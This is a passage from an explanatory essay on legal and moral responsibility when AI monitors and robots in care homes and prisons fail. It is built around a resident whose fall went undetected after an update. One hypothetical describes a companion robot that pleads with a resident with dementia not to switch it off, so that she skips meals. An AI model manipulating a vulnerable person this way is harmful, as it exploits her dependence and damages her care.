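The maker knew about the threshold and the manager knew that this home had stopped its rounds, but neither knew both. A one-sentence warning in the release notes that slow falls might no longer trigger an alert could have prevented the death.

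### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think nobody can fairly be blamed for certain harms done by autonomous systems. Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. But Matthias argued that if a machine learns from experience, neither of them can in principle predict its behaviour, so neither can be morally responsible or liable for it. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

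In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked who should answer when an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity. The programmers may have warned that it would sometimes choose the wrong target, and they designed it to make its own choices. The commanding officer sent it but could not control those choices. Punishing the machine makes no sense if it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought a war can be fought justly only if somebody is responsible for the deaths, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

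Edith's case has no such gap, because an engineer chose the number 75 and could have tested its effect. Suppose instead that the software learns how each resident normally moves. Edith likes to sit on the floor to sort her photographs, and after some weeks the software treats her being there as normal. Although nobody could have predicted that particular mistake, the maker could have predicted that a system that learns this way would eventually ignore something dangerous. The maker could have made it raise an alert after ten minutes on the floor, whatever it had learned.

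Sparrow's conclusion is also harder to defend in a care home than in a war. Some falls are nobody's fault, and a home does not wrong a resident just because she has such a fall.

A common reply to both philosophers is that people who choose to use an unpredictable machine remain responsible for it, as a dog's owner may have to answer for a bite she did not foresee. In another version, somebody senior accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. The owner of Edith's home could sign such a statement before the home starts using the monitors. The family would then have somebody who must explain, apologise and pay, and the owner would have a reason to ask about updates. Signing would not make her guilty of something she could not have known. The statement would also be of little use if she could delegate her responsibility to the night carer.

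### When the nearest worker takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a different danger, that the wrong person gets the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an accident with an automated system, the nearest worker, who had little control, may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

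The same question arose in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Prosecutors decided that the car's operator, Uber, was not criminally liable, but charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators had also criticised Uber's safety culture. The driver was at fault, but Uber had assigned her to watch a machine that seldom required intervention, and people are bad at that kind of monitoring.

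Edith's carer is easy to blame because her name is on the rota and dismissing her costs less than hiring a second carer. A fair investigator would ask whether another competent carer, with the same information and the same 30 residents, would have found Edith sooner. If not, the investigator should look at the people who set the threshold and the rota. But a busy shift does not excuse dishonesty, such as falsifying observation records, which staff did before Morgan-Rose Hart's death.

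### What a family would have to prove

Liability depends more on particular duties than on finding one guilty person, and several people can be liable for the same death. The main types of legal action differ in who can be held liable and what a claimant or prosecutor has to prove.

| Route | Who answers | What must be proved | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence (England) | Usually the home, sometimes the maker | Lack of reasonable care that probably caused the harm | Already, under long-standing case law |
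| Care regulations (England) | The care provider | Unsafe care that led to avoidable harm or a significant risk of it | Since April 2015 |
| New EU product liability law | The maker, or an importer | A defect, damage and a link between them, with help on proof | To products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 |
| Right to life (UK courts) | Public authorities | A real and immediate risk that they knew or should have known about, and no reasonable response | Since October 2000 |

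#### Negligence and the home's own duties

If Edith's family sued the home in England, they would have a good argument that it had been careless, because it had ended the rounds, left one person in charge of 30 residents and tested nothing after the update. They could sue the carer as well, but an employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work, and the home has the insurance.

Causation would be harder to prove. The monitor did not cause Edith's fall, so she would have broken her hip anyway. The claim is about the hours she spent on the floor. A doctor would have to say that finding her at two o'clock would probably have saved her life. If she would have had only a 40% chance of surviving, the claim for her death would normally fail, although her family could still claim for the pain she suffered while she waited.

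English regulations also require care homes to provide safe care, use equipment safely and have enough competent staff, though they do not specify how many. The Care Quality Commission can prosecute a provider whose unsafe care causes avoidable harm. The provider has a defence if it took all reasonable steps, but the manager's failure to test the monitor would make that hard to argue. A conviction leads to a fine but does not compensate the family. The provider must also tell the family what happened and apologise.

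#### The new EU product liability rules

In Germany, the family could also claim against the maker under new product liability rules. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and explicitly counts software as a product. Nicolas (2026) reported in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's version takes effect on 9 December 2026 and covers apps and AI systems.

The family would have to prove that the monitor was defective, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The court must consider the needs of the people the product is intended for and, if its purpose is to prevent harm, any failure to do so. One missed fall would therefore be evidence of a defect but not enough to prove one, since no monitor detects every fall.

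Several rules would help the family with evidence they do not have:

- Once they have shown that their claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as tests comparing the two thresholds. If the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, they need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the maker can try to prove otherwise.
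- The maker cannot escape liability by showing that the monitor was safe when it was sold, if its own later update made it defective. The same applies if it failed to supply an update needed for safety.
- It cannot pay the family less because the home had too few staff.

If the maker is outside the EU, an injured person can claim against the importer, which matters for buyers of Chinese robots. But the directive gives them no claim against the care home, which only used the product. It also covers only certain damage, mainly death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data. A patient who felt frightened and watched but did not become ill would need another legal basis for a claim.

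Most machines now in care homes fall under the old law, which still covers products placed on the market before 9 December 2026. If a maker substantially changes an older monitor through an update, a family could argue that the new rules apply. Courts have not yet decided how large such a change must be.

England still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the old European law. Under that Act, a maker has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. Edith's monitor became worse two months after delivery. That timing would help a family claiming in Germany, but it might defeat her family's claim in England.

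A second European law would have made it easier to prove fault against users of AI, such as the home. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But that Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI, and does not entitle Edith's family to compensation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discussed the problem of dividing responsibility among the many companies that contribute to one AI system. The product liability directive partly solves this for injured people, because they can claim the full amount from any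 liable company and the companies must then divide it among themselves.

#### When the state has to protect life

Suppose the same monitor misses a prisoner who collapses in his cell after harming himself. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect life, and people in custody depend on the state for almost everything. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that authorities breach this duty if they knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to a particular person's life and did not take reasonable steps to avoid it. British courts have applied this test to prisoners, detained psychiatric patients and, since 2012, some voluntary patients.

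If officers knew the man was suicidal, the prison could not defend itself by saying it had bought a monitor. His family would need to show only that reasonable steps would have had a real prospect of saving him, not that they probably would have saved him. The family would normally have one year to bring the claim.

Care home residents have weaker protection. A private home must respect Convention rights if a council arranges or pays for the resident's care, but many residents pay for their own. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court also rejected an Article 2 challenge over the inquest into the death of Jackie Maguire, a care home resident who had not been free to leave. For Edith's family, a negligence claim would be more realistic.

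### Which machines do the product rules cover?

Liability law comes into play after an accident, whereas product rules are supposed to prevent it. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties, including human oversight, on high-risk systems. A frail user does not automatically make a system high-risk. The classification depends on the product's legal category and its intended use:

| System | Likely position in the EU |
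|---|---|
| Monitor for vital signs, sold as a medical device | High-risk, with duties from August 2028 |
| Fall sensor sold as a general care aid | Often outside the high-risk group |
| Software that predicts violence by prisoners | Probably high-risk, with duties from December 2027 |
| Robot that reads emotions from residents' faces or voices | High-risk, with duties from December 2027 |
| Delivery robot | Machinery rules, with new AI requirements by August 2028 |

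Edith's monitor might therefore fall outside the strictest rules if the maker sold it as a care aid rather than a medical device. Patient lifts that use AI can also fall outside them. In the EU, AI in a medical device is generally high-risk only if an outside body has to assess the device, and lifts are usually low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, a system already on the market when those rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. If a company has sold one unit of a model by then, it can keep selling identical units. Systems intended for public authorities, which should include state prisons and public hospitals, must still comply by August 2030, but a private care home could use an exempt model for as long as it works. The exemption also gives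 makers a reason to avoid significant design changes, including some that would make a product safer.

#### Bans and disclosure

Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that exploits vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if it materially distorts a person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might cover a companion robot that led a resident with dementia to stop going to meals by pleading with her not to switch it off, but probably not one that only made her fond of it.

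Another ban covers AI that infers emotions at work or in education from faces, voices or other bodily data, except for medical or safety reasons. It protects staff more than the people in their care. A manager cannot lawfully use software to check on a lounge camera whether carers look cheerful, but can use it to analyse residents, subject to the high-risk rules. A prisoner might be able to argue that the ban protects him while he works in the prison laundry, but it would not apply in his cell.

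Companies must also design AI that talks to people so that those people know it is AI, unless this is obvious. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's summary, notes that most of the transparency duties have applied since August 2026, although other parts of the Act were postponed. Livana, the French telephone on which an AI speaks as a resident's grandson, is hard to reconcile with this duty, because a notice that satisfies the resident's daughter does not tell the resident herself who is speaking.

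#### Robots that move

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery applies from 20 January 2027 and covers hazards such as crushing, unexpected movement and tampering with control systems. It excludes machines specially built for police purposes, and a supplier could argue that this exclusion covers a prison robot with pepper spray. The regulation also matters in Northern Ireland. A memorandum by the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (2026) lists it among the EU laws in the Windsor Framework, the agreement on trade rules there.

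The Commission has yet to write the regulation's requirements for high-risk AI, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The general safety requirements still apply in the meantime, but EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, points out that manufacturers have no harmonised machinery standards for AI to follow.

The best-known standard for care robots is ISO 13482, published in 2014. It covers mobile servant robots, machines that physically assist a person and machines that carry one, and addresses hazards such as collisions, instability and failed stops. Panasonic's Resyone, a bed that turns into a wheelchair, was among the first products certified under it. The 2014 edition excludes medical devices and robots for military or "public force" use, so it does not cover many patient lifts or a robot like PROTECT. Certification also does not cover whether a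 home has enough staff to use the machine safely.

### Japan and the United States

The case for partly blaming the state would be stronger in Japan. Since 2021 the health ministry has let certain nursing homes have fewer staff on duty at night if they have monitors for every resident and meet other safety conditions. For 26 to 60 residents, the minimum falls from two carers to an average of 1.6, with at least one always present. In a Japanese home with 30 residents, the law might have allowed Edith's carer to work alone for part of the night because the home had monitors, including the one that failed.

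American prisoners must prove more than European ones. In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), the Supreme Court held that an official violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment only if he actually knows of a substantial risk and disregards it, not if he merely should have known. An officer who relied on a prisoner's silent wristband could say he did not know anything was wrong. But if he dismissed an alert, the wristband's log could give the family the proof they need. Suits against a product's maker follow state law and do not depend on what the officer knew.

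### How failures come to light

All these routes depend on somebody discovering what went wrong, but the home might record Edith's death only as an unwitnessed fall. The monitor raised no alert, so its alert log is empty for that night. The carer has never heard of the threshold, and the manager has no reason to look it up.

Because Edith died after an accident, a coroner in England would investigate. Coroners can question witnesses and must report a danger that could cause more deaths. Those who receive the report have 56 days to reply, but the coroner cannot order them to change anything. If Edith had survived with a permanent disability, there would have been no inquest. Care homes must also notify inspectors of deaths and serious injuries, and families can complain to an ombudsman if they know that something went wrong.

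Makers of medical devices have their own reporting duties, which Great Britain tightened in June 2025. American nursing homes must report deaths that a medical device may have caused, normally within ten working days. The same rule does not cover American jails, even if they use similar devices. These reporting rules also generally do not cover a delivery robot that knocks a resident over, or a fall sensor that its maker does not sell as a medical device.

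A single home would also struggle to notice a faulty update. Suppose each home has one fall a week at night, and the update cuts the share of falls the monitor detects from 95% to 85%. One home would go from missing a fall about every 20 weeks to missing one about every seven, which could easily look like bad luck. Across 400 homes using the monitor, missed falls would rise from 20 a week to 60, and anyone who pooled the reports would see the change quickly.

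There seems to be no public register that records accidents involving robots and monitors in care homes, psychiatric wards and prisons, or that counts how many are in use. Without that count, ten accidents could mean that a machine is dangerous or just that it is widely used. The EU's future machinery requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on reporting serious incidents, but only for high-risk AI, and near misses would still go mostly unreported.

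A useful report would include the software version, the alert settings, the date of the last update and the number of staff on duty. Aviation also lets crews report mistakes confidentially, so that others can learn from them. If Edith's carer did not expect her manager to use the report against her, she would be more likely to mention that the monitor had missed two falls the month before.

### Should the machine itself be answerable?

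Making the machine a legal person that can be sued may seem simpler than dividing responsibility among so many people. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year. The idea has some precedent, since companies are legal persons and also lack feelings. A robot with its own insurance fund could give an injured resident one clear defendant.

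But the money would still have to come from people or companies. The maker would have less reason to test its next update if its liability were limited to a small fund. Compulsory insurance could pay residents just as quickly while keeping the maker and the home liable. Legal personhood would not solve Sparrow's problem either. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this problem the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. A court could order the destruction of Edith's monitor, but her family would be unlikely to feel that anybody had answered for her death.

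Pope Leo XIV made a related objection in a speech to AI scientists on 30 October 2026. He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. AFPBB News reported that he also said the people who develop AI agents must clearly bear responsibility for what the agents do. The practical point doesn't depend on his religion, because a company could use a machine's legal status to avoid blame, much as it might use an overworked carer. Managers could also hide behind that status. In Edith's case, the developers raised the threshold, but the manager took the second carer off the night shift.
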